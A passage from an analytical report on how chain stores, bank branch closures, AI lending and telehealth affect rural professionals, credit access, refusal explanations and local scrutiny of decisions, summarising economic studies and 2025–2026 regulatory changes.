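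That does not suggest that professionals left in large numbers, though the Nebraska study could have missed such a loss. Hall and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between counties but not for Walmart's choice of where to open. If the company picked counties that were about to grow, the growth could have hidden a loss of work for local professionals. The employment figures are also incomplete for smaller rural counties, where losing one office would matter most. The analysis of employees used only 428 yearly observations, compared with 810 for the analysis of offices.

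Hall and colleagues call research on Walmart and professional firms relatively sparse, and the studies they review don't count law offices separately. Bankers and insurance agents are a poor proxy for lawyers, whose departure would matter more for contesting and appealing decisions. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often lawyers left.

### Local incomes

Even if few professionals lost shops as clients, their clients may have been poorer afterwards. *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power* (Wiltshire, 2023) compares counties that received their first Supercenter with 39 counties where local efforts had blocked Walmart's attempt to open one. For each county that got a store, it uses a weighted average of counties from this group that resembled it before the opening. Five years after the opening, total employment was 3.1% lower than in the comparison, and total earnings were an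 estimated 4.3% lower, though the earnings figure is less certain.

Using only counties that Walmart wanted to enter makes the comparison fairer, because they presumably had what the company was looking for. But these counties had also managed to keep it out, at least for a time. In Potsdam, New York, residents spent years fighting their town's approval of a store. If such places were unusually well organized, and this also helped their economies, the comparison may overstate the harm from Walmart.

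Lehner, Parolin and colleagues (2024), in *Monopsony Power and Poverty*, followed individuals instead of county totals. After a county's first Walmart Supercenter opened, poverty rose by about 2 percentage points, and annual household earnings fell by about $4,230, or 6%. Goetz and Swaminathan had similarly found, in *Wal-Mart and county-wide poverty* (2006), that counties with more Walmart stores did worse on family poverty during the 1990s.

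Lower prices offset some of this. Wiltshire cites an estimate that cheaper groceries at Supercenters were worth 3% of average household income. Lehner and colleagues' poverty measure leaves out this benefit because its thresholds follow national inflation rather than local prices.

A fall in local incomes could reduce a lawyer's business even if no shop closed, since people can put off making a will or go without legal advice. Lower incomes could also give people more decisions to dispute. Lehner and colleagues found that government transfers rose by $200 per household a year, or 16%, so residents depended more on the offices that decide who gets benefits. But none of these studies measured legal fees or appeals.

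### From shops to households

Walmart took some business clients away from local professionals but left most of their household clients. A lawyer could still earn a living from house sales, divorces and wills. AI could compete for both households and businesses, and an accountant could lose a shop's work even if the shop stays open, because the owner may let software do the books. Nebraska's banks and insurance agencies may have held up because they had plenty of other customers, which is less reassuring if AI offers all those customers a cheap alternative.

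A shop needs its accounts done every year, while a family may go a decade without hiring a lawyer. Steady fees from shops could therefore keep open an office that households alone could not support. If so, a town might lose the lawyer who handled its occasional benefit appeals even if AI took over only routine business work. This is plausible, but the Walmart studies did not test it.

In another respect, the comparison favors AI. Nobody in town can hire Walmart's legal department to dispute a Medicaid refusal, but the local lawyer's former clients can use an AI legal service, and so can people who never had a lawyer. The lawyer can use the same tools and perhaps take on cases that used to cost too much to handle.

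An AI service would not take over a lawyer's unpaid civic work, though, such as organizing neighbors against a bad county decision. Goetz and Rupasingha call the loss of social capital an externality, meaning that it harms people outside the transaction. A family choosing a cheaper way to write a will would have as little reason to consider that harm as a shopper choosing a cheaper store.

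## Bank branch closures and lending by AI

When a bank closes a branch, the town may lose a loan officer and that person's knowledge of borrowers. This loss is more direct than when a chain store displaces a local shop and the town's accountant may lose a client. Banks also report how much they lend and where, so researchers can measure the effects of a closure far better than they could for the loss of accountants or lawyers. Branch closures are therefore a good test of whether distant lenders can replace local judgment. They provide less evidence about local scrutiny, because loan officers work for the bank and mostly make its decisions rather than dispute them.

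### Why loan officers had authority

A bank's head office can always overrule a branch, but this is risky if the loan officer knows things that head office cannot check. Suppose a builder's bank balance swings widely from month to month. An officer who has dealt with him for ten years knows that his customers pay late but always pay, while head office sees only the swings. She can write "reliable customers" in the file, but head office can't tell whether she wrote that from experience or because she wants to close the deal. It has to trust her or decide with less information. If it usually trusts her, she has the real authority, even if the bank's rules give it to head office.

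*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes this kind of discretion at a large German bank before it adopted AI. Its loan consultants had to refuse some people, such as the unemployed, but could approve a borderline case at a higher interest rate. One consultant said that years of experience gave a feeling for what works, and that widely varying monthly expenses were a reason for suspicion. Such discretion lets loan officers act on hunches as well as on what they know about a borrower.

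It is unclear whether losing such an officer does much harm. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Ranish, Stella and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a bakery with ten employees that wants a larger kitchen and a delivery van. Bankers at the nearby branch know its cash flow and its place in the local economy, and may lend on that basis. If the branch closes, the owner has to build trust with someone else. But the bakery's accounts may be clear enough for a distant lender to judge, or the loan officer may find a job at another bank nearby and keep the bakery as a client.

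### Lending after a branch closes

In *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, Nguyen (2019) used bank mergers as a natural experiment. When two banks with branches in the same neighborhood merge, they often close one of the branches. She compared neighborhoods with such an overlap to others in the same county. Both banks in each merger had at least $10 billion in assets, according to Chicago Policy Review's *In Small-Business Lending, Technology Hasn’t Replaced Face-to-Face Contact*. Banks of that size are unlikely to merge because of conditions in one neighborhood.

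After a bank branch closed, new lending to small businesses fell by $453,000 a year, or nearly 10%, from a base of $4.7 million. It stayed low for up to six years, for a total of about $2.7 million in lost loans. The effect faded within six miles and was worse during the financial crisis. Mortgage lending barely changed.

The contrast with mortgages suggests that soft information was the important factor. Mortgage lenders rely mostly on credit history and proof of income, which any office can read, while lenders to small firms often rely on the loan officer's opinion of the owner and the owner's plans. If the neighborhood had simply been declining, mortgage lending should have fallen too.

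Chicago Policy Review reports that Nguyen found neither reduced competition nor stricter standards at the buying bank explained the drop. In neighborhoods where only the acquired bank had a branch, the merger changed the branch's owner but left no overlapping branch to close, and lending did not fall significantly. The merged bank also typically had another branch nearby, so business owners could still visit one, though perhaps not one where anybody knew them.

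A bank needs to know less about a mortgage borrower because it can sell the house if the borrower stops paying. The mortgage result therefore can't fully separate the value of soft information from the value of collateral.

### Effects on firms and towns

Ranish and colleagues followed small firms instead of loans. They used census data from 1990 to 2020 on businesses with a single location and up to 20 employees, and studied mergers between banks in the top 1% by number of branches. Closures within 5 kilometers of a firm typically removed about a quarter of the branches there. Closures on this scale reduced a firm's employment growth by about 4 percentage points over five years. New firms also opened at a rate 1.3 percentage points lower in the following year, or about 14% below average.

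The evidence on jobs is weaker than the evidence on loans. Without the merger method, Ranish and colleagues found almost no relationship between closures and employment. They also cite earlier work by Greenstone, Mas and Nguyen, who found that cuts in bank lending had close to zero effect on small firms' employment.

The estimate by Ranish and colleagues also excludes areas where no two large banks have branches near each other, because a merger between large banks could not close a duplicate branch there. Closures might be most worrying in these areas, which had an average of between four and five branches nearby, compared with 36 in the areas studied. They suspect that closures do more harm where they leave no bank at all, but their method cannot test this.

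Sweden comes closer to that situation. Amberg and Becker (2024), in *Banking Without Branches*, report that the country went from almost 1,900 branches in 2001 to about 750 in 2023, and that 43 of its 290 municipalities no longer have one. The large banks made their deepest cuts in different years. Nordea, for example, closed 39% of its branches in 2012, while Handelsbanken closed 29% in 2021. So a town that depended on Nordea lost branches earlier than one that depended on Handelsbanken, for reasons that had little to do with either town. Amberg and Becker used each bank's national closures and its share of the branches in each municipality to predict how many branches that municipality would lose.

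When a municipality lost 30% of its branches, bank credit to local firms fell by 6% over three years. The chance that a firm lost its loans altogether rose by 4.8 percentage points. Small firms, risky firms and firms with little collateral lost the most. Among firms that depended on banks, sales and employment fell by 4% to 5%, and their chance of going out of business rose by 1.6 percentage points. Investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly. That fits the soft-information explanation, because both can serve as collateral.

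The damage also spread to local firms without bank funding. Their sales fell by about 4% if they sold goods or services that people buy nearby, but did not change if they sold to wider markets. Law and accounting firms often depend on nearby clients. The finding is therefore indirect evidence for the second link in the argument about local checks, since a town's professionals could lose income because their clients lost credit. Amberg and Becker did not examine law or accounting firms separately.

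None of this shows that banks should have made the lost loans. Some of the risky firms in Sweden may have been poor borrowers that a friendly branch manager had kept in business. But Amberg and Becker cite a study of Portugal by Bonfim, Nogueira and Ongena, in which firms that had to change banks because their branch closed paid higher interest rates than firms that changed by choice, even though they defaulted less often. This suggests that the new banks underestimated some good borrowers, though firms that choose to move can also shop around for a better rate.

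### How AI changes lending at a distance

Most of these branches closed because customers had moved to online banking or because banks had merged. The closures show what can happen when a local lender leaves, but AI could make the lender that replaces it better at assessing borrowers it doesn't know.

There is some evidence that AI helps banks lend to distant small businesses. Piao, Wang and Weng (2025), in *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, used confidential census surveys in which the share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used AI more lent significantly more to distant small businesses, about which they had less soft information. These borrowers also paid lower interest rates and defaulted less often than distant borrowers at banks that used AI less. Distant lending increased more in poorer areas and in areas with fewer banks.

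Better-run banks might both adopt AI and lend more widely. To separate the effect of AI from that of good management, Piao and colleagues used each bank's distance from AI vendors to predict how much AI it would use. Banks near a vendor might also find it easier to hire skilled staff, which could itself affect their lending. But cloud services, other software and hardware did not have similar effects, so a general advantage in technology or staff is a less likely explanation.

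The results on interest rates and defaults are encouraging because a bank could easily lend more by accepting worse borrowers, whereas here lending seems to have reached more people while selection improved. But only people who receive a loan can default on it, so a lender could have a low default rate while wrongly refusing many applicants, for example by turning down everyone unusual.

It is unclear whether this distant lending makes up for lost branches. Swedish firms lost credit even though nearly every household in the Nordic countries banks online. Amberg and Becker think digital lending to businesses has lagged behind services for households, and cite a 2022 survey in which managers of medium-sized US banks said they were half as likely to offer small-business services digitally as retail services. AI has improved a great deal since these data were collected, and current models can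 read the letters and explanations that earlier scoring systems ignored.

New technology can also make branches more useful. Amberg and Becker cite research by He and colleagues in which investment in information technology improved branches' ability to collect and pass on soft information. They also cite a study in which Italian branches became more productive and made better loans when they got broadband. A bank could therefore use AI to support local officers if it judged them worth their cost.

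### Long-standing borrowers in a crisis

A loan officer who knows a firm may keep lending to it through a few months of terrible figures. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, tested whether banks that use AI for credit scoring still do this. They compared loans to about 170,000 Italian firms in 2019 with loans in 2020, when Covid-19 struck. Only nine of 124 banks used AI this way at the start and 14 by the end, but these banks made over a third of the loans by value. The researchers measured how much soft information a bank had about a firm by the length of their relationship.

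At banks without AI, long-standing borrowers got less new credit and paid higher interest in 2019, probably because the bank knew that they would find it hard to leave. In 2020 the same relationships protected them. Compared with normal times, the effect of a long relationship became more favourable to borrowers, by 1.36% for lending and 0.09 percentage points for interest rates.

AI banks treated long-standing borrowers better in 2019 but gave them no additional protection in the 2020 crisis, when a long relationship brought extra help at other banks. Even so, the terms these borrowers got during the crisis did not differ significantly between the two kinds of bank.

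The difference is clearer in firms' total borrowing. Firms with longer relationships with their main lender had about 5% more in term loans during the crisis than similar firms with shorter ones. The advantage was only 2% for firms that got half of their credit from a main lender using AI. The effects on investment and employment were smaller.

Ruzzier (2025), discussing the paper in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, points out that larger banks are more likely to use AI and tend to rely less on relationships. The results could therefore reflect bank size. The Italian government also guaranteed many loans in 2020, and banks without AI may have directed these guarantees to their oldest clients. Because Gambacorta and colleagues compared each firm's treatment at different banks, they had to leave out firms with only one bank, such as a shop that has used the same local bank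 for 20 years. These firms made up 37% of the original observations.

### A lender that brought loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang Province, China, whose loan officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided alone. The company then hired new officers, who now receive the system's recommendation and make the final decision.

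The company brought people back because the AI was refusing so many applicants that the company had trouble growing, not because it had found the AI's judgment to be poor. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses.

The system draws on more than 20,000 variables. The officer adds an online meeting of about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. Of the loans that officers approved in 2024, the AI had recommended refusing 61%. The officers were also more generous than the AI in the terms they set:

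| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Loan officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Lender's profit (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers' decisions earned the company about 1.7% less on average than the AI's terms would have. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but a small number of large losses pulled their average down.

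These figures don't show whether officers were right to override the refusals. The AI suggests an amount and an interest rate even when it recommends refusal, and Chen and colleagues used those terms to estimate how much profit the AI's loans would have made. For the overridden cases, they were therefore mainly testing how well the officers set terms, not whether the company should have lent. The data also leave out applicants whom the officers refused.

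The officers' comments on each loan show more clearly what the officers contributed. Some described a borrower's relationships with suppliers and customers, or explained a lawsuit. One noted that the son of a borrower in food processing was willing to help pay the interest. Officers added more profit when they used such information, especially when they overrode a refusal.

These officers gathered soft information over a video link, which may matter for small towns. They did not need to live near the borrower, although the company also has local branches and staff who bring in applications. A half-hour video call would not give an officer ten years' knowledge of a builder's customers, but it was enough to learn things that 20,000 variables did not capture. A distant lender could restore some human judgment this way without reopening a branch.

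### Favoritism and bias

The Chinese study also shows weaknesses in human decisions. Officers added less profit when they had personal connections to the borrower or to the employee who had brought in the application. They also did worse in the half hour before dinner and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. Measures of favoritism and pressure to meet targets were each associated with a loss of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 yuan per 100 yuan lent, and measures of soft information with a gain of about 0.2 to 0.9 yuan.

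If personal ties lead a loan officer to approve weak applications, equally qualified strangers are at a disadvantage. Software that ignores those ties can treat both groups more equally. Chen and colleagues also describe two studies in which machines outperformed people. In one, by Liu, loan officers at a small-business lender used fewer facts than the model did and put too much weight on the most striking ones. In the other, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, people who assessed car loans set prices too low in order to win business.

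The American results on distance are also relevant to bias. Local loan officers can use their knowledge only to assess people who come to the branch, and banks have sometimes avoided opening branches in Black neighborhoods. If AI leads banks to lend more in poorer areas with few branches, the loans may reach people who never benefited from local officers' discretion.

But these studies measured profit, lending and default, not discrimination by race or sex. Software can also treat groups differently without any officer intending it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used to assess borrowers can act as proxies for unfair lending. For example, a model that is not given an applicant's race may still use rental history, which can differ by race for reasons unrelated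 to repayment.

Lenders can also reduce favoritism without removing the officer. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults in staff evaluations. After that, personal ties did less damage and soft information helped more, but fatigue and complicated cases became a bigger problem, perhaps because the new policy made the job more demanding.

### What a refused borrower learns

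Someone who thinks a refusal is wrong needs to know the reason for it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain refusals in an adverse action notice. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the Act covers business credit as well as consumer credit.

The reasons a lender states have to be specific. The law firm Venable (2023) gives an example from Regulation B. If a lender considered only references from banks, it should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The applicant then knows which references to improve.

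PYMNTS explains that a lender must also name any outside company whose report it used, so a refused applicant's rights can depend on how the lender obtained a rental record. According to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*, the applicant can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute its contents.

These rules work best when a record is wrong. If the notice mentions a missed rent payment that never happened, the applicant can show a receipt. The rules help less when the facts are right but the model's conclusion is wrong. Suppose a model gives the builder a low score because he has irregular deposits, a new address and a trade in which many firms fail. Each fact is true, and none would have led to a refusal by itself. If the notice lists irregular deposits, he has no error to correct, and he cannot tell whether steadier deposits would have changed the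 result.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency in charge of Regulation B. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed notices about decisions by complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) advised that lenders using AI may not simply pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons don't fit the case. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

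The withdrawals removed the agency's advice, but a lender that uses AI must still give specific reasons for an adverse decision. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, and none concerns adverse action notices. Lenders now have less official guidance on what counts as a specific reason when a complex model makes the decision.

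Even a perfect notice does not oblige the lender to reconsider the refusal. The applicant can contest it with the bank, but federal law provides no higher reviewer she can appeal to simply because the bank misjudged her. Some states are adding their own rights. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show people the data behind an AI refusal and let them correct it.

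### Loan officers who cannot overrule the AI

A loan officer could help a refused applicant by explaining the decision or disputing it with head office. Mayer and colleagues studied what happens when the officer can no longer change the result. They compared three settings in which employees had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule: loan consultants at the German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company, and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. The research at the bank ran from 2019 to 2025 and included interviews with 55 consultants and 15 customers.

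Since 2017 the bank's consultants have entered a customer's details and clicked a button to get a decision. If the system refuses the customer, it gives the consultant a page of reasons, which may not help much. One consultant could not understand why the system had refused someone with an above-average income and no debts for an "unstable financial situation".

Many consultants turned the screen away so that customers could not see the page, and gave their own explanations, which were sometimes invented. One said it was convenient to blame inflation for a new income threshold because the customer could not know otherwise. The consultants feared that customers would see no reason to visit them if the software made every decision.

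A false explanation is worse than none for someone trying to correct a mistake. A customer who is told that his income is too low has no reason to check whether the bank recorded his debts correctly. German banks do not have to follow Regulation B, but the behavior is close to what the CFPB's 2023 circular tried to prevent. The behavior also suggests that keeping a person in the branch is not enough to preserve local judgment, since branch staff kept doing the work after the authority to decide had moved to the software.

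Customers seldom objected. Mayer and colleagues watched a consultant tell one man that he must have a bad entry in his credit history. The man knew of no debts and found this strange, but did not pursue it. Some customers assumed that the consultant knew best, and others thought about trying another bank.

Applying to another bank is often a sensible response to a refusal, and an option that people refused Medicaid do not have. It can get a good borrower a loan without anyone having to admit a mistake. But the first bank learns nothing from it, and if both banks rely on similar models, the second may make the same error.

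The outcome was different at the seed company, although sorters there also began by hiding the AI's output and blaming familiar defects such as poor color. They worked with the same supply managers every week, and the managers complained that "color" was too vague to help them decide where to send a batch. The sorters studied the machine's images, learned what the patterns meant for growth, and began reviewing the images with the managers in regular meetings.

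A loan applicant may come to the bank only once in several years, too rarely to push for better explanations in this way, but an accountant who helps 20 local firms apply for loans each year might be able to. He could compare the refusals, notice that one reason keeps appearing where it makes no sense, and raise it with the bank. Mayer and colleagues did not study such intermediaries, but their comparison suggests why losing them could matter even if each borrower still gets a written reason.

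But better explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions. The seed sorters still could not reverse what the machine had done. Their new skill helped managers answer buyers' complaints and sometimes refuse refunds. The managers may have been right, but an expert who is good at explaining a system's decisions can also make its mistakes harder to challenge.

### Looking for patterns in refusals

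Some errors come to light only in an audit. The main legal tool against discrimination has been disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and has no good business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. This suits automated lending, where there may be no intent to find but statistics can show a model's effects.

The 2026 changes to Regulation B removed disparate impact from the federal rules on equal credit. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The CFPB holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered unintended effects. Disparate impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, which KPMG (2026) notes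 have not changed. PYMNTS reports that the OCC, which supervises national banks, is also giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development organizations in Massachusetts sued in October 2026 to challenge the new rule. The association's members work in neighborhoods that have trouble getting credit, and national legal organizations are handling the case. As with the audits of home-care formulas in Missouri, people who know the borrowers are working with distant specialists.

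Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided in August 2026 to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what went wrong. Those accounts could have helped an advocate in one state discover that people elsewhere had received the same puzzling refusal.

Studies in several countries measure how much credit people get, and they suggest that branch closures reduce credit for small firms while AI extends credit over longer distances. None of them counts how many refusals were wrong, or how many borrowers contested a refusal and had it reversed. In the Chinese data, officers approved thousands of loans that the AI would have refused, but they did so before the applicants had received a refusal they could contest.

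The merger method could help fill this gap. Researchers could compare neighborhoods that lost a branch with similar ones that kept theirs, and see whether refused applicants became less likely to dispute the decision, or to win if they did, where the branch had closed. They would need lenders' records of reconsidered applications as well as loan records.

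## Telehealth, AI clinicians and rural care

Telehealth is medical care at a distance, mostly by video or phone. As in bank lending, distant providers compete with local ones, but here the distant provider is a licensed doctor who may be better than the local one. Rural doctors also matter more for local scrutiny than loan officers do, because they can dispute an insurer's refusal on a patient's behalf. American states removed barriers to telehealth in different years, and two groups of researchers used those changes as natural experiments to test whether rural doctors and hospitals lose income to telehealth.

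### Equal pay for remote visits

Hospitals used to be unsure whether insurers would pay for a video visit. Before the pandemic, 36 states and Washington, DC, passed "parity" laws that make Medicaid and private insurers pay as much for remote care as for care in person. Cornaggia, Li and Ye (2022), in *Virtual Competition and Cost of Capital*, compared the gap between rural and urban hospitals in each state before and after its law, using states without such a law as a baseline. Rural and urban hospitals in a state face the same state economy and policies, so a bad year for the whole state should not distort the result.

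After a law passed, the average rural hospital's profit fell by about $1 million a year relative to urban hospitals in the same state. Much of that gap arose because urban hospitals earned more. Cornaggia and colleagues estimate the rural hospitals' own loss at 0.6% of their assets, or about $380,000, though their coefficients imply a slightly smaller loss.

The interest rate on rural hospitals' new bonds also rose by about 0.2 percentage points compared with urban hospitals' bonds. Rural hospitals borrowed more often, apparently because less cash was coming in, and they cut staff, intensive-care units and doctors' average pay. Over nine years, an affected rural hospital was about 6 percentage points more likely to close than other hospitals. That estimate seems high, since only 88 of roughly 2,000 rural hospitals in the sample closed between 2010 and 2020, but some increase in the risk of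 closure is easier to believe.

Cornaggia and colleagues estimate that telehealth payments came to only about $340 million nationwide in 2019. Even if all of that money had come from the rural hospitals in the sample, it would average $170,000 per hospital, so video visits alone can hardly explain the losses. The in-person visits that followed may explain more, because a surgeon who holds the first consultation by video may also perform the operation, which pays far more. In private insurance claims, 82% of rural telehealth patients chose an urban provider, and about 37% of rural patients later saw their telehealth provider in person.

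The laws had no significant effect on hospitals' borrowing costs where rural broadband was worst, and the costs rose most where it was best. A general decline of rural hospitals would probably not follow that pattern.

The published version, *Financial Effects of Remote Product Delivery* (2024), reports the same kinds of losses and concludes that some communities lose access to acute care. Its sample was nearly the same size, with 4,244 hospitals according to TechTarget's *Lack of telehealth services hurts rural hospital finances*, compared with 4,281 in the working paper.

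Before the pandemic, a telehealth patient commonly sat in a local clinic during the video call, and the clinic charged a fee for hosting it. The clinic earns no such fee when a patient calls from home, so evidence from that period may understate telehealth's current effects.

### Licenses to practice in other states

A doctor generally needs a license in the state where the patient lives. Since April 2017, the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact has let a doctor in one member state obtain licenses in the others through a single application. In *Healthcare across Boundaries*, Zhou, Li and Burtch (2022) followed almost 140,000 physicians from 2013 to 2018 and compared those in member states with those elsewhere. They also studied hospitals and, according to their summary slides, insurance claims.

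| Change after a state joined the compact | Rural providers | Urban providers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare payments to physicians | −5.6% | +1.9% |
| Hospital revenue | −4.6% | +2.6% |
| Hospital inpatients | −3.2% | +3.9% |
| Rural patients' telehealth spending | −15.1% | +7.6% |

Rural patients' in-person visits to urban providers after a first telehealth visit also rose, by 8.6%. Zhou and colleagues call this a gateway effect, and it resembles what Cornaggia and colleagues found under a different set of laws. It means a rural hospital can lose even work that can't be done by video.

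For a doctor with the sample's average Medicare income of $194,000, a 5.6% cut is about $10,900 a year. That would hurt but would rarely close a practice by itself. Physicians with high online ratings used the compact more, and those whom a medical board had disciplined used it less, so some rural patients were probably switching to better doctors.

The 5.6% fall is puzzlingly large given how few licenses the compact added, even though a few busy specialists can take a lot of patients. Sklar (2024) quotes Shannon MacDonald, a radiation oncologist who spent months and thousands of dollars getting licenses in six states through the compact, and who wrote that less than 1% of physicians use it. In Zhou and colleagues' data, joining the compact added about 0.015 licenses per physician, or one for every 67 physicians, and the data end less than two years after the compact began.

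Two of the researchers' checks support their account. States that announced early that they would join the compact showed no effect until it started, and rural doctors in areas with very poor broadband did not lose income. The abstract of the published *Healthcare Across Boundaries* still includes the finding that payments moved from rural to urban providers, and HealthExec's *The telehealth paradox* reports the same percentages for physicians and hospitals, citing the paper.

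Together, the two studies are better evidence for the second step in the argument about local checks than the research on Walmart was, because they measured professionals' income directly. But neither counted the doctors who left, and a hospital's profits can fall for years while it keeps every doctor who argues with insurers.

### Whether rural patients got healthier

The working papers seem to contradict each other about patients' health. Zhou and colleagues found that deaths from six of seven chronic diseases fell by 8% to 16% in the rural counties of member states. Cornaggia and colleagues looked at five of the same diseases, including diabetes and heart failure, and found no significant fall in rural death rates after parity laws.

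The most likely reason is the data. Zhou and colleagues used public figures for 1,405 counties from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which hides county death counts below ten to protect privacy. At least half of the yearly county records in their sample show no heart-attack deaths, although the median county had about 78,500 people and would normally have some every year. The hidden counts seem to have gone into the analysis as zeros. If so, a fall from ten deaths to nine would appear as a fall from ten to none. This would exaggerate small changes, especially in rural counties, where the counts are often close to ten. Cornaggia and colleagues obtained the uncensored records from the CDC.

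The speed of the improvement is also hard to believe. Zhou and colleagues' estimates include a 15% fall in rural deaths from Alzheimer's disease within two years, although no drug available at the time slowed the disease. They also found about 1.2 fewer pneumonia deaths a year at each affected rural hospital. This is a count rather than a rate, and a hospital that treats fewer patients will tend to record fewer deaths even if its care is no better. The published abstract does not mention mortality.

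I would be wrong to read the other result as proof that telehealth does nothing for health, though.

Gains for some patients could have offset losses for others. Cornaggia and colleagues cite research by Troske and Davis that found rural ambulance journeys took 76% longer after a hospital closed. The figures for diabetes and kidney disease do not include people who bleed to death on the way to a distant emergency room.

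### Choosing the right distant doctor

Neither of these studies measured one potential benefit of distance. A national service can choose among all its doctors to find one who is good at what the patient needs, while a patient who goes to the nearest clinic gets whichever doctor works there. Dahlstrand (2023), in *Defying Distance?*, estimated how much this choice could help, using records of about 200,000 patients and 150 doctors at a Swedish company that was Europe's largest provider of digital primary care.

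The company assigned patients in the order they arrived, so among people who logged in at the same time, the choice of doctor was close to random. This avoids the usual problem in comparing doctors, that those with sicker patients have worse results. Dahlstrand used one part of the data to estimate each doctor's skill at three tasks: preventing hospital stays that good primary care can avoid, following the guidelines on antibiotics, and informing patients well enough that they did not book another visit in person. Doctors who were good at one task were not reliably good at the others. Dahlstrand then used the rest of the data to find which doctors did best with which patients.

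Almost all the reduction in avoidable hospital stays came from a small group of patients. For the 1% at highest risk, seeing a doctor in the top 10% at preventing such stays could cut them by 90%. For low-risk patients, it made no detectable difference. Suppose a high-risk patient has a 10% chance of an avoidable stay with an ordinary doctor and a 1% chance with one of the best, while a low-risk patient does equally well with either. If the low-risk patient was assigned the better doctor, swapping the two patients' doctors would prevent nine stays per hundred such pairs, though perhaps with a slightly longer wait.

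Dahlstrand simulated matching patients to doctors across the whole service, keeping the same doctors and working hours. Matching reduced avoidable hospitalizations by 20% while reassigning only 2% of patients. It helped more than giving the better doctors up to 70% more hours. The patients at highest risk were often poor, so matching assigned poorer people to the doctors who were best at preventing these hospitalizations. Avoidable hospitalizations rose when the simulation instead assigned those doctors to the richest patients, as can happen when good doctors settle in prosperous areas.

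The 20% gain is relative to random assignment within a digital service, so it does not show that a distant doctor does better than a local one who has known the patient for years. The risk scores also relied on patients' earlier diagnoses and hospital stays, so much of the information that distant matching would need came from local, in-person care.

Still, the study is strong evidence that distance can improve judgment, and it shows how a large service could audit its doctors. If a village doctor misses warning signs twice a year, neither the doctor nor anyone else in the village may ever learn that other doctors miss them less often. A company with 200,000 patients can detect such differences among its doctors if it chooses to look.

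### Specialists who kept their old patients

Rural patients benefit from better doctors elsewhere only if those doctors take them on. Jorem, Wilcock and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, tested this with Medicare records on 17,742 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses from 2018 to 2023. They compared specialists who held at least 99% of their 2021 visits remotely with those who held at most 40% remotely.

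By 2023, the share of visits with rural patients had risen by only 0.88 percentage points more in the first group. For a specialist with about 250 such Medicare visits a year, that is about two extra visits. Visits with patients from counties without a psychiatrist did not rise significantly. A sizeable part of the changes came from existing patients who moved farther away but kept the same specialist.

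According to Brown University's *Growth in telemedicine has not improved mental health care access* (2026), the heaviest users of telemedicine saw 3.6 percentage points fewer new patients. Telemedicine may make it easier for existing patients to keep seeing the same specialist, which is good for them but leaves fewer openings for new patients.

The results may not hold for newer services. Jorem and colleagues included only specialists who had practiced throughout the six years and had rarely used telemedicine before the pandemic. They therefore left out clinicians who later joined companies set up to work remotely, and those companies may reach more rural patients.

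Rural areas often had little local mental health care for telehealth to displace. About 80% of rural counties have no practicing psychiatrist, and *Evaluating the Impact of a National Telehealth Outpatient Mental Health Program* notes that more than 75% are officially short of mental health professionals. Spare capacity may explain the contrast with the hospital studies. Unlike an urban hospital with empty beds, a psychiatrist with a waiting list has no reason to look for patients elsewhere.

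Jorem blames licensing, saying it is too burdensome for mental health physicians to get a license in many states. If licensing was still a serious obstacle in 2023, when most states had joined the compact, it is harder to believe that the compact had shifted so much business by 2018.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without an office visit. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and is meant to help patients who have trouble finding or paying for a provider. The AI cannot start a new treatment or change an old one. It can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians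 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

In telehealth, a licensed human still decides, but Utah's pilot is designed to change that. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements for the pilot and the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

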